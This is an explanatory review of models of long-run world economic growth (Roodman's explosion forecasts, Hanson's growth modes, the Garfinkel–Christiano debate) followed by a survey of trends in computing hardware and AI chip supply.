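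Except for Asia and early Africa, the singularities in the table fall between 17 and 29 years after growth stopped following the curve. Short gaps like these are likely because, on a hyperbola, growth of 2 percent a year puts the singularity 50 years away and growth of 5 percent puts it 20 years away. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to an industrial economy will therefore find a singularity within a few decades. The date mostly reflects how fast the economy is growing and has little to do with ancient history.

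### Roodman's estimates

Roodman wrote his technical paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with output data that end in 2019. He fitted his random growth model to four versions of the series, which either include or omit Deevey's three early points and use either every year after 1950 or only every tenth year plus 2019. The median explosion year is the date by which output has reached infinity in half of the model's futures that start from 2019.

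| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | Every tenth year | 38 | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |

He mildly prefers the last fit. All four estimates of B lie well above zero and well below 1, so they support acceleration but not hyperbolic growth. The explosion dates range over 32 years, far more than you would expect from the preferred fit's standard error of 8 years.

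How recent data are treated affects the date more than the ancient figures do. Dropping Deevey's points moves the date by 13 years with annual data and 6 years with ten-yearly data. Switching from annual to ten-yearly data moves it by 19 or 26 years, depending on whether Deevey's points are included. The two fits to annual data fail both of Roodman's tests of the predicted range, for even spread and for order, while the two fits to ten-yearly data fail only the test for order.

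When fitted to the longest series and started from output in 1 million BCE, the model gives a 98 percent chance that growth never takes off. Of 99 simulated histories, one reached sustained growth and the rest declined. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been lucky, since only the lucky histories contain people who can write about them. Or the model may leave out something important, such as the Malthusian tendency for income to recover when population falls. The second explanation seems much more likely. The preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, gives a near-zero chance of never taking off and a median explosion year of 1527, with an uncertainty of thousands of years around that date.

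Errors shared across the old figures have little effect on the forecast. Lowering the whole series moved the predicted explosion from 2047 to 2050, and raising it moved it to 2043.

Changing the output series makes more difference. De Long's figures end in 2000, so Roodman cut his own series off there too for a fair comparison. His series then gave B = 0.595 and a median explosion in 2031. De Long's gave B = 0.517 and an explosion in 2022, which did not happen. A lower B usually means a later singularity, but the fit to De Long's data also has faster growth in 2000, at almost 9 percent compared with a little over 5 percent for Roodman's, ignoring shocks. Output grew by about 3.8 percent a year over the following decade.

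The same comparison shows that the forecast moved later as more data were added. Fitting Roodman's own series with data to 2000 gives an explosion in 2031, while including data to 2019 gives 2047, 16 years later.

For population alone, Roodman finds B = 0.558, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a median explosion year of 2175 with a standard error of 48 years. This B is similar to his estimate for output but does not independently confirm it, because early output is mostly population. The explosion year is much later than for output, probably because birth rates have fallen. Fits to income per person work badly. The estimate of B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman uses to represent the richest economies, and both fits imply that income should most likely have exploded before 6000 BCE. Income was nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply, and a single equation of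 this type cannot easily reproduce both patterns.

In a simplified version of Roodman's theory, B = 0.55 means that new technology has become neither much easier nor much harder to produce as the stock of it has grown. American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest that it has become harder. On Roodman's scale, where zero means no change in difficulty and negative values mean increasing difficulty, the American data give about −3, compared with 0.2 from the long series. Even with −3, his formula gives a B of about 0.15, so growth would still accelerate, though far more slowly, provided that all the other inputs, including population, kept expanding with output.

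### The slowdown after 1960

The best evidence against Roodman's model comes from his own tests. When he fitted the model using only earlier data, recorded output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions each time. If the model were right, the chance that any given three consecutive observations would all be that high is 1 in 1,000. He tested 14 dates, so the chance of at least one such run among them is about 1 percent. The industrial revolution looks like a break with earlier history, or at least like something this equation does not describe. Garfinkel goes further and doubts that the data from before the industrial revolution show smooth acceleration at all.

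The next departure was in the opposite direction. The calculation of the fitted rates below uses the constants of Roodman's preferred fit, starts each period from actual output and leaves out random shocks. The other columns come from his data, and all figures are averages in percent a year.

| Period | Output growth, fitted | Output growth, recorded | Population growth | Growth in income per person |
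|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Output grew faster than the fitted curve in the 1960s, about as fast in the 1970s, and more slowly after that. By the 2010s, the world economy was growing half as fast as the equation predicted. No single period is decisive, because the model allows for very large shocks, and even the shortfall in the 2010s is only about one standard deviation. The steady movement from well above the curve to well below it is much harder to explain by chance.

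The usual explanation is the fall in fertility. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Galor argues that better technology raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. That broke the feedback loop between output and population, which had been the main reason to expect growth to accelerate.

This explains the end of acceleration well, but the timing of the slowdown less well. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points, and slower population growth made up a little over half of that. The rest came from income per person, whose growth more than halved between the 1960s and the 1980s. Lower birth rates could eventually slow income growth by leaving fewer people to do research, but anyone born in the 1960s was at most 20 in 1980, so something else must have slowed income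 growth in those years.

Roodman is reluctant to treat the slowdown as permanent. He points out that earlier slowdowns also ended, each followed by a burst of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He may be right, but during those recoveries people still had more children when they could feed them.

### Davidson's case for discounting the forecast

While working on his own report about explosive growth, Davidson came to think, contrary to his first impression, that Roodman's model rests on weaker theory than the standard projections, which assume steady technological progress. He changed his mind because models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth afterwards. Roodman's model assumes in effect that population still grows with output, as it did before the demographic transition.

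He also objects to where the forecast starts. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for its recent growth rate. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7 percent growth, whereas over the previous twenty years the world had averaged about 3.5 percent and the richest economies about 2 percent. With Roodman's B, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, and the early doublings take longest, so starting at 7 percent skips the slowest part of the acceleration.

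The growth equation shows how much this matters. The time needed for growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

(1/B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁)

With B = 0.55, growth takes about 20 years to rise from 7 to 30 percent, about 46 years from 3.5 percent, and about 85 years from 2 percent. Davidson's simulations, which include random shocks, also reach 30 percent later when initial growth is slower. The median date for 30 percent growth is 2043 in the original model, about 2075 if growth in 2020 is set to 3.5 percent, and 2110 or later if it is set to 2 percent.

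He does not claim that the adjusted versions are better, since they may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. The 2 percent version also applies the growth rate of rich countries to the whole world. But the 3.5 percent version changes only one thing, to match the record, so a date in the 2070s reflects the long-run trend more fairly than 2047 does.

Davidson's most important objection is to using the forecast to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Some people had reasoned that history points to explosive growth within decades, that only AI could cause it, and that AI must therefore be coming soon. Davidson replies that the forecast assumes a working feedback loop. AI might restore the loop, but a model that assumes the loop already works cannot predict when that will happen. He thinks the model is useful for little beyond indicating that growth could accelerate dramatically.

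### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not believe the infinities either, and thinks they arise because the model leaves out things that become important at high growth rates. Inventions take time to spread, people adapt their behaviour as circumstances change, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. Allowing for delays would replace infinity with a very large number, and he considers AI the most plausible route to a boom on that scale. Allowing for natural resources could replace infinity with a collapse. In his simulation with a depletable stock of resources, their slow natural renewal brings the boom forward by about a thousand years, and a collapse follows.

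He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In another simulation, he started two imaginary economies with the same population and almost identical stocks of technology, capital and skills. The first, with 0.03117 units of each, stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second, with 0.03107, slowly decayed. Steady growth almost never happens in his equations when every input depends on output.

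The finding of instability depends more on the equations than on the data. Any model with a positive B and some decay has a tipping point, with explosion on one side and decline on the other, so instability in the simulations is expected. The historical data provide the estimate that B has been positive, but most of the support for that estimate comes from centuries when output still determined population. The equations allow only explosion or decline, yet for the past sixty years the world economy has grown at 3 to 5 percent a year, with no lasting acceleration and no collapse.

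## Did growth speed up smoothly or in a few jumps?

A positive scale exponent B means that growth was faster when the economy was larger, but growth need not have sped up gradually. Suppose a population stays level until 1700 and then grows by 2 percent a year. A regression of growth on size will give a B well above zero, although the growth rate changed only once. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, uses a similar example to argue that fits to the whole record cannot distinguish an old trend from a recent break.

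The answer affects how likely another speed-up is. If growth has accelerated smoothly, each doubling of output should bring a somewhat higher growth rate, and the slowdown since the 1960s is an interruption. If growth has jumped between modes, long stretches of steady growth are normal, and the chance of another jump depends on how often jumps happen. The two obvious candidates for past jumps are the arrival of farming and of industry.

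The warning signs differ too. If growth accelerated smoothly, world growth would pass through 5, 7 and 10 percent before going higher. Before a jump, world output could grow at its usual rate while a small part of the economy grew at the new rate. Hanson found a possible example in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He considers the link weak. Watching for fast-growing activities would also produce many false alarms, because most of them slow down before they are large enough to affect total output.

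In the comments on Garfinkel's review, Christiano sketches how this might look with AI. An automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds 10.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted his curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. He started from De Long's preferred series, which adjusts for new goods. He replaced Deevey's early population figures with about 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The table gives results from the May 2000 version of his paper. It covers both the sum of four exponential terms and the model he preferred, which joins three terms with a more flexible formula. A mode leads from the date when its term becomes the largest.

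| Mode | Doubling time, four terms | Leads from | Doubling time, three terms | Leads from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

On this reading, only a few of the thousands of large changes in economic history altered the underlying growth rate. Hanson suggests that the faster modes did not start earlier because a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. In a variant of this explanation, the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy.

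In the three-term fit, farming took over abruptly and industry slowly. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology helped farmers.

The hunting mode has the least evidence behind it. Growing from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, which over 1.99 million years gives the fitted doubling time of 230,000 years. The two end points therefore determine the result almost entirely. Roodman points out that the earlier figure, a genetic estimate, describes a breeding population, not everyone alive. He also found an apparent arithmetic error in the source of the 750,000 BCE figure. Kenneth Weiss assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million people, not half a million.

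The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was in the middle of a long transition to this mode. His fitted constants imply that output would double in a little over 13 years from 2000, but it took 19. De Long's adjustment would add 0.7 percentage points a year to actual growth, which would shorten the 19 years only to about 16. The recent slowdown is therefore evidence against this version of the jump model, though weaker evidence than it is against smooth acceleration.

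### The next mode

Hanson used the speedups in past transitions to estimate how fast the next mode would grow. In the three-term fit, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. For a third ratio, he compared hunting with the evolution of animals, whose maximum brain size had doubled about every 34 million years. Output under hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode.

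He estimated the timing in the same way, by calculating when output would have doubled as many times in the industrial mode as in an earlier one. The three-term fit gave 1976 and 1996, both past when he wrote. The four-term fit gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if the industrial mode lasts as many doublings as brain growth did.

Much of the regularity in the three ratios comes from the choice of model. One of the growth rates is for brain size rather than output, and the hunting rate depends on guesses about prehistory. The four-term fit gives industry a 15-year doubling time, so the step up from farming is only 57-fold. Another step of that size would bring a doubling time of about three months. Hanson's own four-term projections ranged from less than three weeks to four years.

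The forecast also changed substantially between versions, although no new transition had occurred. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a doubling time between one month and four years, possibly within the next 50 years or so. By December 2000, Hanson was writing of a doubling time measured in days, though he said the evidence suggested this only weakly.

*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but says there is no very strong reason to think they do. That seems right. Two transitions in output, one of them in prehistory, are enough to show that large jumps might be possible, but far too few to establish how large the next one would be.

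Even so, a history of jumps does not rule out a singularity. In the comments on Garfinkel's review, Roodman remarks that Hanson could have extended his logic to the revolution after the next one, which could come within days and have a doubling time of seconds. Hanson's own ratios imply a doubling time of hours, but the waiting times would still shrink towards zero, much as they do in the smooth model.

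### Garfinkel's case

Garfinkel found very little support for the idea that growth accelerated steadily from the start of farming. He thinks a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows much about growth before then. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

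He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the figures were accurate and regressed population growth on population, using data up to 1700. He got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes a growth rate proportional to population (B = 1) but not exponential growth (B = 0). B becomes significantly greater than zero only when the data run to about 1750.

Giving long intervals more weight makes B significantly above zero for most of the period before the industrial revolution, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew from 4 to 5 million in that interval, or by 0.004 percent a year, and then by 0.034 percent a year over the next thousand years. When Garfinkel removed the 10,000 to 5000 BCE interval, the result was again not significant. A jump at the start of farming would also produce an observation like this, so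 it is poor evidence for smooth acceleration.

Roodman's objection that rejecting B = 1 does not reject every B above zero has some force here. The range of −0.2 to 0.5 is strong evidence against Kremer's version of the theory, but its upper end is just below Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had written much of the review with B = 1 in mind, partly because the archaeological graphs are too crude to distinguish zero from values much closer to it than 1 is. He suggested a more explicit standard. With accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, a supporter of the long trend should expect an estimate of B not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his existing range is almost exactly at that threshold.

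Garfinkel also defended leaving out the later data. Kremer offers his theory as an explanation of the industrial revolution, so the rise in growth at that time cannot distinguish it from rival explanations. Its distinguishing prediction is that growth was already rising beforehand. Garfinkel agrees that discarding the modern figures would be wasteful for Roodman's purpose, which is to extrapolate the trend.

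### Running the growth rate backwards

Christiano accepted that the early data are poor, but argued that they still do not fit constant growth between the two revolutions. If the world grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate would imply growth by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, in the ten thousand years before that. That is too much growth to be plausible, even given the uncertainty about prehistory.

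Output in Roodman's series grew about fivefold over that period, but population grew only about 3.5-fold. The same calculation for population gives a factor of about 1,700, which implies a population of 100,000 in 10,000 BCE. If the comparison ends in 1500, the factor is 450 and the implied population is about 380,000. The lowest published estimate for 10,000 BCE is 1 million, so the argument still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

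Christiano pointed out that it also depends on the population in 1 CE. If that population was higher and only doubled by 1500, the same growth rate implies about hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which he finds far more plausible. He therefore provisionally agreed with Garfinkel that the 1 CE figure is too uncertain to establish whether growth sped up before 1500.

### The population in 1 CE

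McEvedy and Jones estimate that world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Average growth was therefore ln(170/4)/10,000, or 0.037 percent a year, before 1 CE and ln(425/170)/1,499, or 0.061 percent a year, from then to 1500. If the 1 CE figure were 50 percent higher, growth would have slowed after 1 CE instead of speeding up. Only the 1 CE figure varies in the table.

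| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Where the figure comes from | Growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE (percent a year) | Growth, 1–1500 CE (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Smooth curve with B = 0.56 | 0.029 | 0.116 |
| 170 | McEvedy and Jones | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 | Constant growth | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 255 | McEvedy and Jones plus 50 percent | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 330 | Highest published estimate | 0.044 | 0.017 |

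An increase of 36 percent is enough to remove the acceleration. That is small relative to HYDE's stated range for that date, 58 to 406 million, which includes the estimate in every row. McEvedy and Jones's figure is also the lowest of the published estimates, so replacing it with almost any other weakens the case for acceleration.

Changing one figure at a time exaggerates the problem somewhat. HYDE has 232 million people in 1 CE, almost exactly the number that gives constant growth in the table, but it also has slightly more people in 10,000 BCE and about 500 million in 1500, so growth in its figures still rises from 0.040 to 0.051 percent a year. If McEvedy and Jones's figures for 1 CE and 1500 were too low by the same percentage, growth between those dates would not change. The figure for 10,000 BCE matters less, because lowering it to 1 million raises the earlier growth rate only to 0.051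 percent, still below the later rate of 0.061.

The row for 75 million shows that smooth acceleration also fits these centuries poorly. Without random shocks, a curve with Roodman's exponent for population has to pass through about 75 million in 1 CE to match the other two dates, and every published estimate is much higher. On such a curve, a population that took ten thousand years to grow from 4 to 170 million would reach 425 million less than 600 years later, but the actual population took until 1500. Shocks such as plagues could account for some of the delay.

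McEvedy and Jones's figures therefore show too much acceleration for constant growth and too little for Roodman's curve. Christiano similarly says that discarding the figures removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. The remaining evidence shows very slow growth over the longest periods and clear acceleration after 1500, which both sides already accepted.

### Regional archaeological series

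Garfinkel looked for better evidence in radiocarbon series for particular regions, such as China. Most of the series show population surging within a few thousand years and then levelling off or falling. Archaeologists often attribute the surge to intensive farming. Average growth over the millennia containing these surges was about the same as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, which suggests that growth did not trend upward between the two periods. Roodman called this his favourite part of the review, because it suggests that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each region.

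Christiano was less persuaded. Researchers placed the turning point at a different event in each region, and he suspected that they had chosen each event by looking for where the curve turned up. He also compared the graphs with simulations in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. Two unrelated exponentials joined together fitted the simulated data well, even though the simulations contained no real break. He also worried that people who take up farming leave different remains, so the number of dated objects can jump when the population does not.

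Garfinkel had read only the published graphs and summary statistics and had not run any tests of his own on the data. He thought there was about a one in three chance that these series are practically useless for this question.

The steady growth that Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found in radiocarbon dates fits neither smooth acceleration nor a jump at the start of farming. Their growth rate is more than a hundred times that of Hanson's hunting mode, so if both figures are right, the speed-up must have begun before farming.

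When Garfinkel published his review, Alex Lintz was analysing the archaeological datasets more rigorously. Garfinkel expected that work to replace most of what he had written about them.

### Growth after 1500

The records are better from 1500 onwards, and Christiano thinks they clearly favour continuous acceleration. In Roodman's series, output growth averaged about 0.2 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 0.8 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1 percent from 1870 to 1913. It then dipped to 1.8 percent before reaching 4.7 percent between 1950 and 1970, more than twenty times the rate from 1500 to 1700.

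A simple switch between two exponentials would have been faster than the actual change from farming to industrial growth. If farming output doubles every 860 years and industrial output every 15, the growth rate takes about 97 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the two rates. Roodman's figures suggest that this took nearly twice as long. Hanson could match the slower change only by adding an extra term or a constant that stretches the transition, and Christiano objects that a model with so many adjustable parts ought to fit well.

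Garfinkel replied that a change of economic system need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, because new methods spread unevenly. He sees the centuries after 1500 as consistent with one long transition. Those centuries include several events that raised growth and might not be part of any older trend.

Crops from the Americas are the clearest example. Potatoes and maize grow on land that is poor for wheat or rice, so their arrival let farmers in Europe and Asia feed more people. China's population apparently more than doubled during the eighteenth century, but by one set of estimates, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. Garfinkel concludes that this growth came from new land and new plants, with little innovation. Christiano came to agree that China's burst of growth looked like a blip.

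But the same event can also support the other side. Ships brought the crops across the Atlantic, and better ships came from earlier technological progress. Garfinkel acknowledges that the exchange of crops could be part of the feedback loop rather than an accident that interrupted it.

In an explanation that Garfinkel takes from the economic historian Robert Allen, expanding trade created a boom in English textiles, which raised wages. High wages made it worth inventing machines that saved labour, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Growth then came to depend on invention instead of trade, and it spread to other countries. Coal can't explain the acceleration before 1800, because it mattered little until the nineteenth century.

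Christiano thinks this account leaves the main event unexplained. If trade had already caused a great acceleration before the tipping point, a forecaster would have needed to predict that earlier acceleration. He also objects to long lists of differences between farming and industrial societies. Seven causes that changed independently would produce gradual growth, so a sudden jump requires a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel thinks they changed within the same few centuries and that some caused others, but he admits that the causal stories are never quite satisfying.

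The theory that larger populations have more ideas has a harder time explaining where growth sped up. By Garfinkel's account, China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain but made little technological progress while Britain produced most of the key inventions. Growth has also differed greatly between modern countries for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history. If bad institutions can slow a country's growth that much, removing a barrier can produce a jump without any change in population.

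These cases are good evidence that size alone does not determine growth, but weaker evidence against a smooth trend for the world, because random differences between countries can average out. Christiano considers a delay of 500 years ordinary in a model with as much randomness as Roodman's, so Britain industrialising before China is little evidence against such a model.

The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, argues that every improvement has diminishing returns. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Growth looks continuous when such improvements come in quick succession and seems to stall when they are far apart, so his account doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He adds that an improvement must affect a large part of the economy to show up in total output. A brilliant advance in manufacturing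 in 1300 would barely have changed world output, because most people worked on farms.

### How much depends on prior judgement

The data rule out a single constant growth rate for the whole record. They also show that growth after 1700 was far faster than any plausible average for the preceding ten thousand years, and that the change took centuries. They cannot establish whether growth was already speeding up between the spread of farming and 1500, which is where the two views differ most.

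Christiano fills the gap by preferring the simpler model, since one equation with random shocks needs fewer assumptions than a separate growth rate for each era. He adds that people take the idea of three eras seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in two revolutions, and that this belief comes from the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

Garfinkel gives more weight to historians, who rely on much more than estimates of world output. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed constants describes both foragers, who could not accumulate much property, and an economy running on coal. Hanson's clean exponentials are one alternative to smooth acceleration, but Garfinkel does not favour them either. He thinks growth within each era was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

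The estimated chance of another jump also depends on whether time is counted in years or in doublings of output. One commenter on the review observed that Garfinkel's unweighted treatment of history fits a belief that speed-ups are equally likely in any year, while Christiano expects them to come after a certain number of doublings. Two jumps in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which gives a chance of just over 1 percent in the next 80. In Hanson's three-term fit, output has doubled about 26 times since two million BCE, so two jumps is one for every 13 doublings. At the recent pace, output would double about four times in 80 years, which gives a chance of about 27 percent. The second estimate is about twenty times the first, but neither deserves much confidence because both rest on only two jumps.

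Their practical conclusions are closer than their disagreement suggests. Garfinkel thinks someone fully convinced of the jump view should still put the odds of at least one more jump above 50 percent, though he sets no date. Christiano's reading of the historical evidence on whether growth will take off soon is only "maybe, maybe not", and he accepts that decades of slowing growth have made stagnation more likely. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses smooth acceleration to support his claim that this century could bring explosive growth, but he says the claim would still hold, with somewhat weaker support, if history were a series of separate growth modes.

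## How fast has computing hardware improved?

Records of computing hardware cover a much shorter period than records of population or output, but far more growth. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) estimates that the amount of computing a given amount of money or labour could buy rose by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion between 1900 and the start of this century. If growth rates rise with size, the acceleration should be visible in a series that has grown this much.

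Growth in computing can mean growth in the speed of the fastest machine, in price-performance (speed per unit of money, adjusted for inflation), or in the total computing power in existence. A company that buys twice as many chips at the same price per chip can build a machine twice as fast with no gain in price-performance. If it puts those chips into several smaller machines instead, total computing power grows but the speed of the fastest machine does not change.

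### The fastest machines

Since 1993, the Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The leader in June 1993 performed about 60 billion FLOP per second. El Capitan, which led in November 2024, performed 1.74 quintillion, so the record grew about 1.7-fold a year. Growth slowed from an average of 1.9-fold a year up to June 2008 to 1.6-fold a year after that.

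Supercomputers built for AI have improved more quickly. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues studied more than 500 of them and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. Their power needs doubled every year, and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year.

Bigger budgets account for about 70 percent of the growth in the logarithm of speed, since spending grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and speed by a factor of 2.5. Speed per dollar rose 32 percent a year. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with about $7 billion of hardware and a power draw of 300 megawatts. On the same trends, the leader in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so companies may spread their training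 over several sites. If they do, the speed of the largest machine will no longer measure how much computing one project can use.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is faster than the trend in Pilz and colleagues' data, but the period is short and each record reflects a single site.

### Speed per dollar

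Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) traces computing back to hand calculation and estimates a total improvement of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard of comparison. The highest estimate is 45 times the lowest, but over 150 years they correspond to similar growth rates of 24 and 21 percent a year.

Nordhaus's average growth rate for the twentieth century, 30 to 35 percent a year, combines a slow period with a much faster one. He estimates that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2 percent a year. That leaves a gain of at least 100 billion times over the following sixty years or so, which is more than 50 percent a year.

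Other economists have tracked computer prices while holding quality constant. Nordhaus reports that early studies found prices falling by 15 to 30 percent a year, and later ones by 25 to 45 percent. A 45 percent fall lets a dollar buy 82 percent more computing. Official statistics show much slower declines than his own measures, so they probably understate the growth of computer output.

Koh and Magee (2006) assembled six series on information technology, covering storage, data transmission and calculation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to supercomputers. Koh and Magee concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential.

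Most AI work now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, or on similar specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 instead divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them.

| Hardware | Period | Time for speed per dollar to double (years) |
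|---|---|---|
| All computing (Nordhaus) | 1900 to about 2000 | 2.3–2.6 |
| General-purpose processors (AI Impacts) | From 1940 | 2.3 |
| All GPUs in the sample (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| GPUs used in AI research (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 2.1 |
| Best-value GPU in each month (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 3.0 |
| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

The faster rate for GPUs used in AI research is estimated from 26 models and does not differ significantly from the rate for all GPUs. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that some of the gap arose because laboratories switched to better chips over time, rather than because the technology improved faster.

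### The total stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have sold and converts them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at over 15 million when the database appeared, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million by May 2026.

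In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI fit to sales from 2022 to 2025 gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure is a better guide to the present because the older one includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

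Both fits use quarterly sales, and the stock can keep growing faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. If sales had grown sixfold a year until the start of 2024 and 2.5-fold a year from then on, the stock would have grown 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025, and would grow 2.6-fold in 2026.

Nobody outside the companies has counted these chips. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the database's figures for Nvidia and AMD are revenue divided by an estimated average price. In most of the resulting ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. Some quarterly figures are interpolated. For example, analysts estimate that Huawei made about 400,000 of one chip in 2024, and the database shows 100,000 for each quarter. Nvidia's figures start in 2022 and those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only in 2024, though Epoch AI thinks those three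 companies were too small to affect the growth rate much. The database also counts chips awaiting installation and doesn't subtract retired ones.

### Breaks in comparability

Comparing a clerk with a machine means choosing a task for both and deciding how to weigh the clerk's wage against the machine's purchase price. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors brought new designs, so a machine's ranking can depend on the task. These choices matter most for the earliest dates, for which there are few machines to compare.

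The unit of speed has changed too. Older studies count instructions per second, where an instruction may be an addition or moving a number from one place to another, while newer ones count FLOP. Epoch AI lists two estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) for general-purpose processors. Speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years when measured in instructions and every 2.3 years when measured in FLOP. Over fifty years, speed per dollar would grow about 200 times as much at the first rate as at the second.

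Precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number, has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the usual formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Estimates of hardware progress therefore depend on which precision is used. For example, You et al. give the usual rating of Huawei's Ascend 910B as 320 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and its 8-bit speed is twice that. If a chip released five years earlier managed 40 trillion at 16 bits and had no faster 8-bit mode, speed would have grown 8-fold at 16 bits and 16-fold at 8 bits.

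| Measure of speed (trillions per second) | Earlier chip | Ascend 910B | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 40 | 320 | 52% |
| Operations in the fastest format | 40 | 640 | 74% |
| Operations multiplied by bits | 640 | 5,120 | 52% |

The same chip therefore gives a doubling time of 20 or 15 months. Epoch AI uses the last measure for its series on chips sold in 2023 to 2025, so switching to lower-precision numbers does not by itself count as progress in that series. Its estimates of the total stock use 8-bit operations.

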